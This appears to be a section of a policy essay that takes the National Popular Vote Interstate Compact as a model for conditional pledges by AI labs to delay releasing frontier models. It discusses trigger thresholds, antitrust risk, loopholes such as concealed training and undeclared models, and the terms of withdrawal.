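The best working model of a carefully drafted conditional pledge is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which campaigners wrote in 2006 to change how US states choose the president. Each state chooses electors, who formally elect the president, and nearly every state gives all of its electors to the candidate who wins that state. A candidate can therefore lose the national vote and become president, as happened in 2000 and 2016. States that join the compact promise to give their electors to the winner of the national vote, but only once enough states have joined to decide the election.

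The *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* (Vermont Statutes Online, 2011) is short and avoids most of the faults of "we would pause if everyone else did". It takes effect when states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted it "in substantially the same form", and anybody can add up those votes. When a state joins or leaves, its governor must promptly notify all the other governors. The version published by the New York State Senate sets 20 July of an election year as the date for checking the condition.

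A state may leave the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term doesn't take effect until the next president has qualified for office. So a state that dislikes the likely winner can withdraw in June of an election year, but by October it is too late to change how the state's electors are chosen in that election.

National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes* (2016, updated June 2026) lists 18 states and the District of Columbia as members of the compact. They have 222 of the 270 electoral votes they need, so for almost 20 years states have been able to join without changing how they choose a president. In 2015, a sceptic could reasonably have called the compact a gesture with no consequences for the Democratic-controlled states that had joined.

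The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact may soon reach the 270 electoral votes it needs to take effect. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will fully control five more states that could join, and NPR's *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (2026) reports that adding all five would take the compact past 270. Opponents would probably challenge the compact in court, where judges may have to decide whether it needs the consent of Congress.

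There is already a little evidence about the members' sincerity. In 2024 Donald Trump won the national popular vote but lost every state that had joined the compact. If it had been in force, those states would have had to give him their electoral votes. No member has left since seeing what the promise could require, and Virginia has joined. Members may still back out as the compact's total approaches 270 electoral votes.

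Governments could copy this design for AI. Congress could now require a 14-day wait after every new frontier model, rising to 70 days once China and the EU enact the same rule. A later president who disliked the longer wait would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law, and couldn't just declare the condition unmet, as Australian ministers did with their climate pledge.

The comparison fails in one important respect. States with 270 of the 538 electoral votes decide who becomes president whatever the other states do, but AI companies that train just over half of all frontier models can't decide what happens with the rest.

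### Antitrust, hidden training and missing signers

The changes in wording that make a pledge more binding also make the antitrust problem worse. A signed text that names three competitors and sets a date looks more like an agreement between them than a vague remark about pausing does. The theory doesn't help with this, because one of Heitzig's examples of successful cooperation is three firms that jointly cut their output, which is what a cartel does. Oechssler includes oligopolies among the games his method solves "if we ignore consumers' welfare", but a judge would take that welfare into account.

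The unconditional days and most of the duties are much safer, because a company can carry them out by itself. For the rest, the labs could promise the government, instead of one another, that they will support and obey a rule that binds them all. A law modelled on the Interstate Compact would avoid the problem altogether, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves. Researchers could also each pledge to stop work on more capable models for some months once enough colleagues across the industry had pledged the same. That would leave the companies out of the agreement, but the researchers could lose their jobs, and foreign staff could lose their visas.

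Any version that depends on what rivals do is vulnerable to hidden training, because an auditor can check the data centres it knows about but not those that a company or government has concealed. A lab could also get around the waiting period by using an almost finished model for research and putting off declaring it complete. To prevent this, the pledge would have to start the waiting period earlier, for example when any version of the model first beats its predecessor on an agreed set of tests.

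Counting only confirmed days limits the damage from both tricks. A lab that refuses to admit evaluators gets no credit, and its rivals don't have to wait as long. Chinese labs would probably get no credit at first, even if they were holding back. This is unfair to them, but it gives them a reason to admit evaluators.

Rivals outside the scheme gain whenever the members wait, because they can use their newest models for research at once. If the formula counts an outsider as a zero, the average rule automatically shortens the members' waits. This protects the members, but it also lets a single determined competitor halve the restraint of the other four. A pledge could instead take effect once a minimum number had signed, say four of six named labs, so that no single company had a veto.

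Strict terms will put some companies off, including sincere ones whose lawyers or investors object. This loss matters less than it seems when the alternative is an empty promise. If five labs sign "we would pause if everyone else did" and one never intends to pause, none of them will wait. If only two of the five sign the graded pledge and the other three refuse to wait, those two still wait 17.5 days each. But if strict wording drives away one willing lab out of five, the other four wait 35 days instead of 70, so the drafters shouldn't add conditions just to look tough.

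Labs could adapt Oechssler's two offers to start with lenient terms. They could first sign a pledge with 14 unconditional days and a share of 0.3, which comes to 20 days each, while offering to raise the share to 0.8 if all the others agree. A lab that refused even the first version could not easily blame the strictness of the terms.

Companies could strengthen any of these pledges by depositing money that they would lose if they broke them. A government could also make the pledge a condition of a licence, so that a regulator could punish a breach. Signers will want a way to withdraw from the pledge. Requiring six months' notice, and barring withdrawal once a pause has begun, would stop them from leaving just as the promise fell due.
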